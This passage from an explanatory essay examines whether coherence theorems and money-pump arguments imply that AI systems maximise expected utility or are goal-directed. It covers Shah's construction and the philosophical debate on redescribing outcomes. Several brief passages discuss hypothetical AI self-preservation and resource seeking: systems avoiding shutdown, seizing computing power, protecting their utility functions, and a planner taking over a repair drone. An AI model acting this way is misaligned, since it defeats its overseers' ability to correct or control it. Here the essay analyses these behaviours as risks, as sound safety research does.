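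He argues that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails because of the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Let A⁻ be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers A⁻ to B. By transitivity, it prefers A⁻ to every gamble between A and C. So it will pay a penny to eliminate a risk of C, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a million.

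Bales uses the term quasi-exploitation for cases where an agent pays the same price for smaller and smaller benefits. The agent gets something each time, so there is no guaranteed loss. He doubts that AI systems will necessarily avoid quasi-exploitation. For example, a system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would give up some fixed amount to avoid any chance of it. Such a system wouldn't have to hand over £100 to everyone who promised it an infinite reward, because it could look for a better way to spend the money in pursuit of that reward.

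Bales challenges the claim that AI will avoid exploitation by pointing out that some successful institutions don't avoid it. On a board of three directors who vote by majority, two may prefer X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are then circular even though each director's are consistent. Companies in competitive markets still make decisions this way, so either the losses from exploitation are small or majority voting has advantages that outweigh them.

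He expects a similar balance for AI. Immunity has no benefit if nobody makes the damaging offers, and making them requires knowing the system's preferences and having the means to exploit them. Immunity also doesn't protect against fraud, threats or a trader who knows more about the stock market, and the effort spent on making preferences consistent could have gone into learning about the stock market. Calculating expected utilities in full is also computationally intractable when the descriptions of the world are detailed enough, though it is manageable with coarser ones.

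Another drawback Bales describes bears on Grace's question. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and trains a successor with consistent preferences that include A over C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system considers worse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Bales for the view that maximising expected utility can have substantial drawbacks and only limited benefits. It adds that doing so is not always "resource rational", meaning sensible for an agent with limited time and computing power.

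Bales rejects the remaining claim, that we can predict what expected utility maximisers do, on the grounds that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. As with Ngo's traveller, the agent's preferences need not be circular if "an apple at time 1" and "an apple at time 3" are different outcomes.

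Bales's objections therefore apply to different descriptions of the outcomes. If the outcomes are fruit and money, the claim that an AI system will avoid exploitation is informative but may be false. If every moment makes a new outcome, any system can trivially avoid exploitation, so the claim is uninformative about its behaviour.

Bales accepts a weaker claim, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximisers, especially in situations that they are likely to meet and where someone might really take advantage of them. To make predictions from this, we also need independent reasons to expect certain kinds of utility function. These might come from studying current training methods or from an argument that simple utility functions are more likely. Bales suggests that such knowledge of a system's goals may matter more than the formalism. He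 recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, including game theory and informal ideas of goal-directedness.

A commenter on a forum post about the paper defends a more modest use of the theory. A poor chess player may have no better way to predict a stronger player than to expect high-scoring moves. In the same way, someone who can't exploit an AI system might do best to model it as maximising utility, even if it is actually a complicated and flawed process. The commenter admits that this is a little circular, because exploitation is relative to some scoring function, and we would first have to learn that the system can't be exploited relative to that function. The rules of chess settle what counts as winning, but for AI systems in general someone has to choose the measure, for example by setting a training objective. A high score on that measure doesn't show that the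 system is doing well by its own preferences.

### Choices, outcomes and a ranking

The dependence on outcomes and preferences can be made exact. Let h(π, w) be the history that results when an agent follows policy π and chance events turn out in way w. As before, q sends each history to an outcome. Let ≽ be the agent's ranking of outcomes, with ≻ for strict preference. Then π is dominated, relative to q and ≽, if there is an available policy π′ such that

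q(h(π′, w)) ≽ q(h(π, w)) for every w, and q(h(π′, w)) ≻ q(h(π, w)) for at least one w.

If the strict preference holds for every w, π is a sure loss. An agent is exploitable if its responses to some series of offers would be a sure loss.

Whether an agent is exploitable therefore depends on its choices, the set of outcomes and the ranking of those outcomes. The pizza circuit is a sure loss if q records only the final slice and the money and the diner prefers more money, but not if q also records the waiter's trips and the diner values them at more than they cost. The offers and the diner's responses are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the server exploited the diner.

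## Why any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories

We can excuse a diner who pays for three pointless swaps by imagining that they enjoy the waiter's trips. But even behaviour that nobody could enjoy maximises some utility function over histories. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) shows how to construct such a function for any policy.

Shah was answering an argument that relies on coherence alone. The argument is that if we know only that an AI system is intelligent, we can infer that it is goal-directed, and therefore dangerous if its goal is even slightly wrong. One could also argue that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems, but Shah leaves that for another essay. That second argument relies on facts about engineers and training, as does a reply that Yudkowsky posted under Shah's essay in 2026.

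### The recipe

Let h be the history so far and a the agent's next action. Shah's function is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's utility for a complete history is the total over all its steps.

For example, suppose a robot can twitch its arm left or right at each of two steps. Its policy is to twitch left first. After a left twitch it twitches right, and after a right twitch it would twitch left.

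| Complete history | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot's actual behaviour scores 2 and any other behaviour scores less. "Right, left" gets a point at the second step because the policy prescribes a left twitch after a right one. With n steps, following the policy scores n and any departure from it scores at most n − 1. This is still true when chance affects what the robot observes, because following the policy scores a point at every step regardless of the observations.

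Shah notes that the construction had already appeared in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The researchers propose training a model of a user's intentions from the user's feedback, and using it to reward an AI agent. To show that a suitable reward function exists, they take H, the set of histories in which the agent behaves as it should, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. They add that existence isn't enough in practice, since the model may be unable to represent this function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of feedback. The philosopher James Dreier had also made much the same point as Shah about human choices.

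### A flaw and two repairs

A researcher who worked on that paper pointed out in a comment that Shah's version can fail if the agent has some control over how long it runs. Suppose the robot has up to three steps and can switch itself off at any of them. Its policy is to switch off at the first step and, if it is still running after that, to twitch at each of the other two. Switching off immediately ends the episode with a score of 1. Staying on scores 0 at the first step, but the robot then scores 1 for each of the two twitches, because the policy prescribes them, for a total of 2. The policy therefore doesn't maximise the utility function that Shah's method produces from it.

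Shah replied that he had assumed episodes never end, in which case a departure can't gain the agent any extra steps. The commenter's repair, which also covers episodes that do end, gives a point for an action only if the policy produces the whole history up to and including that action. Once the agent departs from the policy, it gets 0 for that step and every later one. Staying on therefore scores 0 + 0 + 0, while switching off immediately still scores 1. In the table above, "right, left" drops from 1 to 0.

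The repaired function has a gap, though. After a departure, all actions are worth 0, so the function doesn't explain what the policy would do after a slip. A formula that another commenter proposed, for a robot that always twitches, can fill this gap if we adapt it to other policies. Following the policy earns 1 point at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third, and so on. All the points after the first step add up to at most

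1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2,

so it is never worth giving up a point now to collect more later. Switching off immediately scores 1, while staying on scores 0 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. A robot that has already slipped still does best by going back to its policy.

Policies that involve chance need a weaker claim, because the expected utility of a random mixture of actions is an average and can't exceed that of the best action in it. If a robot tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch left or right, a utility function can make this optimal only by giving both twitches the same value. But the same function also fits a robot that twitches left nine times out of ten, so it doesn't capture the difference in their odds. One can instead choose the function after seeing what the robot does and give that the highest value, but then the function is no use for prediction.

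### What the recipe shows about a twitching robot

Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with the letter A, and an agent whose response to each possible history was picked at random in advance. The recipe gives each a utility function. None of them can be exploited by the standard of its own function, because no other policy dominates one that always gets the highest available score.

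This is very weak protection. Suppose one of the robot's twitches presses a button that sends its owner's savings to a stranger. The owner is worse off, but keeping the money would have scored lower on the robot's utility function.

It also doesn't follow that the robot wants anything. One commenter worried that a twitching robot might be dangerous, because it couldn't twitch if it broke down and so might try to gain control of resources. Shah agrees that a very capable agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But his robot isn't trying to do anything, and he suggests picturing a random number generator connected to some motors. If this robot breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behaviour gives the highest value to breaking down at exactly that moment.

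Imagine a planner that calculates which actions would earn it the most points for twitching under the formula with the shrinking points. While it can twitch, it twitches at every step, just like a robot with a motor that does nothing else, and the same utility function describes both machines perfectly. If something jams their arms, the simple robot stays jammed, but the planner has a reason to free itself, and the commenter imagines it taking over a repair drone to do so. The person who proposed the formula objected that in the standard mathematical framework an agent can always take any of its actions, so an arm never jams. The commenter answered that real agents can be interfered with.

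Shah argues that if we test what an agent wants by asking which of two histories it would choose given a long time to think, we can apply the same test to a thermostat or a rock. If a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that includes AI systems and excludes rocks. If we instead infer preferences from behaviour, we will always find some, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Grace summarises coherence arguments as advice about "whatever things you care about", but a random number generator doesn't care about anything.

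One objection is that these examples are all stupid, while the machines people worry about are intelligent. Shah answers that a twitching robot could contain an extremely accurate model of the world, including how to bring about all sorts of results, without the model having any effect on its motors. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build machines, and the argument he is attacking was meant to work without such facts. If someone replies that such a machine isn't intelligent because intelligence includes having goals, Shah would ask whether we have to build machines that are intelligent in that sense, or whether something else would be just as useful.

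The standard reasons for fearing utility maximisers all depend on the machine having goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, but he assumes that they have goals and derives the utility functions from those. Shah's recipe produces a utility function without starting from a goal. People also worry that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Shah points out that if a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a slight error might be giving 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The worrying errors are about high-level concepts, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality, and functions built from such concepts are a very special group.

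Shah expects a machine that explicitly stores a utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a stored function has to be relatively simple. He thinks the chance of goal-directed behaviour is astronomically low if the utility function instead assigns a random number to each possible history of small muscle movements.

### Where the recipe stops working

The recipe works only if the agent's actions are part of the outcome. One commenter suggested considering only utility functions over states of the world that contain no record of what the agent did. Suppose that one twitch in each direction brings the robot's arm back to the centre, and that only the arm's final position counts. "Left, right" and "right, left" then have the same outcome, so no utility function can rank the first above the second. A function that gives every position the same value still makes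 the robot's behaviour optimal, along with every other behaviour. If we also assume that the robot prefers more charge in its battery, even that function is excluded, and twitching for no reason wastes charge.

Shah replies that he first wants to know why an AI system would have preferences over states. He thinks there are reasons to expect something of the kind. He uses the recipe only to show that we need such a reason, so it no longer interests him once someone has given one.

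The recipe also deals with only one situation at a time. Shah explains in a later comment that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a way to describe many choices compactly. The diner's eight possible evenings form 28 pairs, but if the diner's choices are transitive, a ranking of the eight is enough to reproduce the choice in every pair. The theorem extends this to the infinitely many lotteries over those evenings, using eight numbers. To test whether the numbers exist, we need to see how the agent chooses between lotteries that contain the same outcomes with different probabilities.

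If we had that information, independence would rule out some agents even when the outcomes are whole histories. Let A, B and C be three histories, fixed down to the last detail. Suppose an agent takes A for certain over a 90 per cent chance of B and a 10 per cent chance of C, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of B to a 50 per cent chance of A, with C as the alternative in both cases. These are the Allais gambles again, with histories in place of sums of money. If we set u(C) = 0, the first choice requires

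u(A) > 0.9 u(B),

and the second requires

0.45 u(B) > 0.5 u(A), or 0.9 u(B) > u(A).

No utility function satisfies both, however much detail the histories contain.

This changes if the histories include the choice itself. Getting A by choosing it for certain is then a different history from getting A by accepting a 50 per cent chance of it. Each of the four options leads to its own outcomes, so there are seven outcomes instead of three. We can then use Shah's recipe again, giving a value of 1 to the outcomes that follow the agent's actual choices and 0 to the rest. When the agent's actions are part of the history, two different actions can't lead to the same outcome, so the agent's choices can't conflict with one another.

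A commenter made the first half of this point, saying that the argument about histories works less well if we know everything a system would do in other circumstances. Shah agreed that maximising expected utility is not an empty description in that case, but asked how anyone could use this in an argument that assumes only that the AI system is intelligent. The commenter was also concerned that readers had concluded that coherence arguments are useless in practice. Even an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food has to use limited resources efficiently, and the commenter expects coherence theorems to yield predictions about it that could turn out to be false. Shah accepts this too, because it is often obvious what counts as a limited resource for a particular system. He objects to the version of the argument made without looking at any particular system.

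### Kosoy on what the theorem was for

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, agrees in a review of the essay that the theorem doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, but doubts that Yudkowsky ever claimed it did. She reads him as saying that a goal-directed agent must maximise expected utility, which makes expected utility the right mathematical model for such agents. She thinks we have other reasons to care about goal-directed agents, because they are the main source of danger from AI and also the most straightforward way to defend against it, since protecting the world from dangerous machines would take sophisticated long-term plans.

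Shah replied that his essay misses that point on purpose. He agrees that the theorem describes how a goal-directed agent should think. But he says readers of Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* come away believing the theorem also shows that AI systems will be goal-directed, whether or not Yudkowsky meant this. Shah adds that he would have found the correction very useful two years earlier.

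Kosoy acknowledges that her reading makes the theorem much less useful for prediction. She writes that knowing that goal-directed agents maximise expected utility "doesn't buy us much", because the claim is empty without further constraints. She concludes that researchers should look for a better setting and better assumptions, while Shah concludes that arguments about danger should start from goal-directedness.

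Shah and Kosoy also disagree about whether a machine can plan without having goals of its own. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds routes that people want to follow and doesn't try to acquire anything. Kosoy answers that Google Maps works only within a model that people gave it. She argues that a generally intelligent system would have to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would show that resources are useful for almost any plan. She thinks it makes little difference if a human carries out the plan, because a person who blindly follows a plan they don't understand is in effect an extension of the machine. The theorem can't settle this disagreement about what planning involves.

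### Fernandez on the best way to predict a system

Ronny Fernandez tries to restore a link between coherence and goals in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepts that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but he thinks a system will seem goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as a utility maximiser.

A model can be best because it takes less effort to use. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but you would usually do better to ask what you would play if you were trying to win. A model can also be best because it is shorter. One program for predicting the twitching robot prints "twitch" over and over. Another simulates the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement that maximises Shah's utility function. The second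 program is longer and no more accurate, so by this test the robot is not goal-directed. Program length depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that changing the language shifts the comparison by at most a fixed amount.

He expects most systems that pass the test to seek computing power and avoid being shut down. If you know what a system maximises, you can often predict its behaviour by imagining what you would do with the same goal, and you would probably do both of these things. He also thinks most systems more intelligent than you will pass the test.

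Shah had already suggested something similar in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, where an agent is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve some goal. Human well-being counts as a goal, but picking actions that start with the letter A does not. Shah likes this concept but thinks that, as an argument for danger, it proves too much. Many people with no technical training, including some of his relatives, find it easiest to predict a laptop by treating it as if it had a goal, and they don't need to worry that it will take over the world. One commenter replied that a mouse also behaves like an agent without being dangerous, and that the danger increases with the power of the optimiser in the best model of the system. That answers the point about laptops, but it means that a system can be goal-directed in this sense without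 being dangerous.

Another commenter doubted that the test would help with a new AI design. To find out whether a utility maximiser is the best model of the design, we would have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) formalises a similar idea. It counts part of a system as goal-directed, with respect to a given utility function, to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it optimises that function. The result depends heavily on which function we use. If the function can depend on the robot's own actions, we can predict the twitching robot perfectly by assuming it optimises Shah's function. Fernandez excludes that function because its description is so long, which adds an assumption about which utility functions to take seriously.

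### Filan on limitless giving

Daniel Filan thinks the main argument of Shah's essay is correct but its title is arguably less so. He would count as a coherence argument the claim that you can't agree to give him a limitless number of dollars for nothing. An agent that obeys this rule is at least somewhat goal-directed, since it must keep its money unless it gets something in return.

Shah suggested the term "coherence theorems" instead, because no theorem forbids him to give Filan limitless dollars. Shah might think that Filan shares his values and would spend the money better, or he might value Filan's happiness and find that giving him money unconditionally is the best way to increase it. Filan replied that he meant theorems that take the ban on limitless giving as an axiom and derive something interesting from it.

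Such theorems could well have consequences for behaviour, but only if the axiom limits what counts as getting something in return. If Filan's happiness counts, Shah gets something in return for his gifts. If the act of giving itself counts, then anyone who gives a gift gets something in return, and even a robot whose twitches send its owner's savings to strangers obeys the axiom.

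## When two outcomes count as different

A rule against giving money away for nothing restricts an agent only if some things don't count as getting something in return. Philosophers have argued about a more general form of this problem since the early 1990s. When someone's choices seem to break an axiom, a defender can often remove the conflict by splitting one outcome into two. Splitting outcomes whenever they differ in any respect is called fine individuation, and philosophers disagree about which splits are legitimate.

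### Maurice and the polite guest

The standard example is a man named Maurice, from the philosopher John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives Maurice's reasons in full. Between visiting Rome and staying at home, he chooses home, because visiting cities bores him. Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it's cowardly to choose Rome over mountaineering, because he sees that choice as cultured.

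With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, which is a circle. Now split "home" in two. Let H(R) be staying at home having turned down Rome, and H(M) staying at home having turned down the mountains. His preferences become

H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M),

and the circle is gone.

The split also affects whether Maurice can be money-pumped. Suppose he plans to stay at home, and a travel agent charges him a euro to go mountaineering instead, another to switch to Rome, and a third to cancel Rome and stay at home. If staying at home is a single outcome, he has paid three euros for nothing. If it is two outcomes, refusing the first offer would have left him with H(M), whereas he now has H(R), provided he sees the last choice as one between Rome and home. He may think the difference is worth three euros.

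The economist Amartya Sen described a similar case, which *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses at length. A guest chooses first from a plate of cake. She takes the medium slice if there is a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice if there is only a small and a medium one. This violates the contraction property, which requires that if you choose an option from a set, you still choose it when options you didn't choose are removed. No set of preferences between pairs of slices fits her behaviour, not even a circular set. She prefers the small slice to the medium one when those are the only two, so the medium one can't be her favourite of the three.

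She is being polite, so she never takes the biggest slice. A version with fruit gives a cycle of preferences like Maurice's. The guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and the host keeps the other. She takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but out of politeness she takes the small apple over the big one. Splitting outcomes helps here too. Taking a medium slice of cake and leaving a larger one is a different outcome from taking a medium slice and leaving only a smaller one. On that description, the two plates of cake have no options in common, so the contraction property doesn't apply.

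If we describe outcomes only as places and slices, we have to call Maurice and the guest inconsistent, though both can give sensible reasons for what they do. But we can't call anyone inconsistent if we allow outcomes to be split in any way. Filipović gives the example of Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences are circular (F ≻ R ≻ V ≻ F), and the feelings behind them have nothing to do with returns. Yet if "Fiat having turned down Renault" and "Fiat having turned down Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb is as consistent as Maurice.

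This works for any circle of preferences. If we label each of Maurice's options with the one he turned down, there are six outcomes: H(R), H(M), R(H), R(M), M(H) and M(R). Choosing between home and Rome then means choosing between H(R) and R(H), which appear in no other pairwise choice. Transitivity restricts preferences only when the same outcome appears in more than one comparison, so no pattern of pairwise choices can violate it. Shah's utility function for arbitrary behaviour relies on the same lack of constraint.

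### Requirements of indifference

Broome used Maurice to attack a view of practical reason that goes back to David Hume, who wrote that someone can prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome 1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. Extreme Humeans hold only this belief, while moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Decision theory seems to suit the moderate view because its axioms restrict only how preferences fit together.

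Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument in steps. Rational preferences are transitive. Maurice seems rational, so to keep transitivity we have to split his outcomes. But if every split is legitimate, transitivity excludes nothing, so there must be a limit. Broome describes two ways to set one:

- A principle of individuation: two outcomes are distinct only when some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other, and otherwise they are a single outcome.
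- A requirement of indifference: two outcomes may count as different, but it is irrational to prefer one of them unless they differ in a way that justifies a preference.

If the option Herb turned down doesn't justify a preference between two identical holdings of Fiat shares, he is irrational under either rule. Under the principle, there is only one Fiat outcome, so his preferences are circular. Under the requirement, there are two, and he has to be indifferent between them, but his other preferences and transitivity commit him to preferring one. Broome regards the two rules as essentially the same condition.

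Both rules depend on judging a preference by itself. Someone who prefers "Fiat having turned down Renault" to "Fiat having turned down Volkswagen" breaks the requirement even if this preference fits with all their others, and a Humean can't accept that. But Broome argues that without some such rule, rationality allows any pattern of choices, which is the extreme view. He concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

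To apply his rule, Broome has to explain which differences justify a preference, and he says they are the ones that affect how good an outcome is. If it really is cowardly to stay at home when you could have gone mountaineering, then H(M) is worse than H(R), and Maurice may prefer H(R). Filipović doubts that this settles many cases. He imagines a Maurice who would stay at home and watch a documentary about mountains, and who would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes H(M) worse, we already have to know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to care about it. If it is, Broome would have to explain why Herb's hatred of certain pairs of shares is any different, and would need something like a list of permitted feelings. If it isn't, Maurice might ask why he should obey a rule that makes him give up an option he values more.

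Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" in the rule ambiguous. It could mean only that the guest's choices make sense given that she wants to be polite. In that case, an observer can count almost any choice as rational by assuming a suitable desire. Or it could mean that politeness is an appropriate thing to want in the circumstances. Decision theorists would then need a theory of when politeness is appropriate before they could apply their axioms.

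The rule also matters for money pumps, because Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. His pumps therefore can't show that an agent is irrational without a separate judgement about what the agent may reasonably care about.

In the blog post *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to building the judgement into the definition of an outcome. He imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference. She picks x over y and would pay to get it instead of y. Under the principle of individuation, x and y are one outcome with one utility, so by paying she violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that she acts exactly as she should given what she wants, but that what she wants is irrational. His objection counts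 against the principle of individuation but not against the requirement of indifference, under which her mistake is also in her preference.

### Humean replies

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, hopes that decision theory can serve as a Humean theory of practical rationality. He accepts that individuating outcomes finely threatens to make its axioms trivial, but he thinks Broome's solution restricts people too much. In his view, the problem comes from letting observers decide which outcomes count as different. An observer can always invent an unusual preference that would make someone's choices fit an axiom, but the person may not have that preference, and if they don't, they have violated the axiom.

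Dreier would therefore ask Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because he cares which option he would be turning down. If Maurice hasn't noticed that his preferences run in a circle, or has noticed and doesn't care, he is irrational.

A further test uses preferences that nobody can act on. A preference is practical if the person could face a choice between the two outcomes, and impractical otherwise. Maurice's preference for H(R) over Rome is practical. A preference between H(R) and mountaineering is impractical, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering is H(M). Transitivity still applies to impractical preferences. Since Maurice prefers H(R) to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, he has to prefer H(R) to mountaineering. Dreier asks him to imagine staying at home with no cowardice involved and to compare that with a climb. If he would rather climb, his preferences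 are circular even when "home" is split into two outcomes. So transitivity can still exclude some combinations of preferences without anyone having to condemn any one preference by itself.

Mamou objects that the test can check the wrong preference. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She goes mountaineering rather than stay at home because she loves skiing, and she chooses Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she stays at home rather than go to Rome, because being in Italy when she could have been at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as sensible as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer mountaineering to H(R), and so fail the test. In her case the test should split Rome, which gives R(M) ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R(H), and check for the impractical preference for R(M) over H. Dreier could extend his test to every possible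 split, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must make all these imaginary comparisons to count as rational.

Filipović objects that the test is too easy to pass. Herb dislikes Fiat only when the alternative is Volkswagen, so if anyone asked, he would probably say that he prefers "Fiat having turned down Renault" to Volkswagen. He has all the impractical preferences that the test requires, so he passes as rational, even though his way of choosing shares looks as circular as before.

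Baccelli and Mongin prefer a rule that follows the agent's actual preferences to one that follows justified preferences, partly for Dreier's reason. But they point out that, in practice, people asked whether two outcomes differ may not understand the question. A dinner guest can explain that she was being polite. Someone choosing between complicated gambles may be able to say that they feared regret, but not whether they regard winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without it as different outcomes.

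Mamou himself defends moderate Humeanism by separating the axioms from the question of how to describe outcomes. He argues that when decision theorists analyse a problem, they assume the description already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can claim that three outcomes are enough to describe what he cares about, or that he needs four, but not both. He is irrational if three are enough, but not if he needs four. The axioms aren't empty, because they determine whether he is irrational under each description. Which description is right is a question for a separate theory of representation, which does not exist yet. Mamou thinks moderate Humeans need not have a view on that question.

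He gives the further example of a well-known framing experiment, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But they also prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die to the certainty that 400 die. The two pairs of programmes have the same consequences, so researchers usually call these answers inconsistent. Mamou notes that this assumes the subjects care only about how many people live and die, and so see no difference between being saved and not dying.

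Mamou's division of labour protects the axioms, but we can't use it to check whether anyone has broken them. Filipović points out that Herb cares a lot about whether the alternative to Fiat is Renault or Volkswagen, so a description that includes everything he cares about will count Fiat as two outcomes, one for each alternative. More generally, if an agent's own interests determine both how to divide up the outcomes and how to rank them, the division and the ranking will rarely conflict. Anyone else who limits the division needs a reason why the agent shouldn't care about something, and the axioms don't supply one. Filipović would rather give up fine individuation and accept that transitivity applies only to some kinds of decision. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also argues that transitivity is a constraint only in some cases.

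Schwarz is content with the result that Broome wanted to avoid. He says that for any behaviour, we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way, and that a general theory of how to pursue one's goals should not count this agent as irrational. Economists, by contrast, want to predict what people buy, so they make utility a function of material goods, and people who care about politeness or regret then become counterexamples. Schwarz thinks the two groups are largely talking past each other. His position is coherent, but anyone who accepts it can predict nothing from the fact that an agent maximises expected utility, and coherence arguments need such predictions.

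### Redescription in three puzzles

Baccelli and Mongin think the debate about which splits to allow has missed other problems. Redescriptions often cover only some of the outcomes they should, and they make no use of existing theories of the feelings they mention. They also tend to rescue an axiom by making it irrelevant. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription under which the axiom, together with the person's other preferences, requires the puzzling choice. To see if this is possible, they take three puzzles and develop each redescription with decision theorists' existing tools.

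For the polite guest, they use Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's theory of choice under social norms. A norm forbids certain options on each plate, and the guest chooses from the rest. When adapted to this theory, the contraction property applies only to options the norm permits. When there are two slices on the plate, the norm forbids the medium one, so the property does not restrict the guest's choice.

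In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines both when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The extra option reveals what kind of house it is. Bossert treats the original invitation as uncertain between tea in a house with cocaine and tea in a house without it, and the second offer removes the uncertainty. Accepting tea is a different option in each case, so the contraction property again doesn't apply. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription works in Sen's cases, but only by making the property trivial.

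Their next case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Yudkowsky's gambles are a simplified version of it. The prize, in millions of French francs, depends on which of one hundred numbered balls is drawn.

| Gamble | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. With A you are certain to be rich, while C and D both probably leave you with nothing, so you may as well try for the larger prize. But no utility function on money fits both choices. Choosing A over B requires

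u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) + 0.89 u(100),

and if we subtract 0.89 u(100) from both sides, we get

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

Adding 0.89 u(0) to both sides shows that C is better than D. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that changing a prize two options share in some states of the world doesn't affect which option you prefer. A and B share a prize of 100 on balls 12–100, and changing it to 0 turns them into C and D.

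Defenders of the principle redescribe the outcome of drawing ball 11. Someone who chose B and drew it gave up a guaranteed fortune, so they get "nothing, with regret". Someone who chose D would probably have won nothing anyway, so they get "nothing, without regret". These count as different outcomes, so the principle no longer applies. But this redescription is incomplete, since someone who chose A and drew one of the first ten balls might also regret missing out on 500.

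Suppose we count all the regrets. Let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 be 0, 10 and 15, and measure regret by how much more utility the other gamble would have given on the same ball. Choosing A risks a regret of 5 and choosing B risks 10, so a person who wants to minimize the largest possible regret chooses A. But C and D differ in the same way on the same balls, so C risks 5, D risks 10, and the same person chooses C. Theories that compare gambles ball by ball in this way satisfy the sure-thing principle, so they can't produce Allais's choices.

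Disappointment works differently, because it compares a prize with the other prizes that the same gamble might have paid. In a theory by the decision analyst David Bell, a prize loses value if it falls short of the gamble's average. The average is 100 for A, 139 for B, 11 for C and 50 for D, so winning nothing is more disappointing with B than with D. Baccelli and Mongin combine this with a rule of choosing the gamble with the better worst result, and claim to get Allais's choices. In fact that rule favours C over D, because falling 11 short is less disappointing than falling 50 short. Weighting the results by their probabilities does work for some numbers. If utility equals the prize, and each million of shortfall takes away 1.1, the scores are

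A: 100
B: 0.10 × 500 + 0.89 × (100 − 42.9) + 0.01 × (0 − 152.9) = 99.29
C: 0.11 × 100 + 0.89 × (0 − 12.1) = 0.231
D: 0.10 × 500 + 0.90 × (0 − 55) = 0.5

This person chooses A and D by violating the sure-thing principle for money, since the value of winning nothing on ball 11 depends on the prizes for the other balls. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription fails here, because a theory of regret keeps the principle but doesn't explain the choices, and a theory of disappointment that does explain them violates it. Schwarz could correctly answer that the scores above are expected utilities if each outcome consists of a prize and a shortfall. But the gambles then no longer share outcomes in the way the principle requires, so the principle is trivial again.

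Redescription works best in their last case, a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains one red ball and two others, each of which is black or yellow. You win $100 if the ball drawn matches your bet. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They seem to think that red is more likely than black but that "black or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", which no assignment of probabilities allows.

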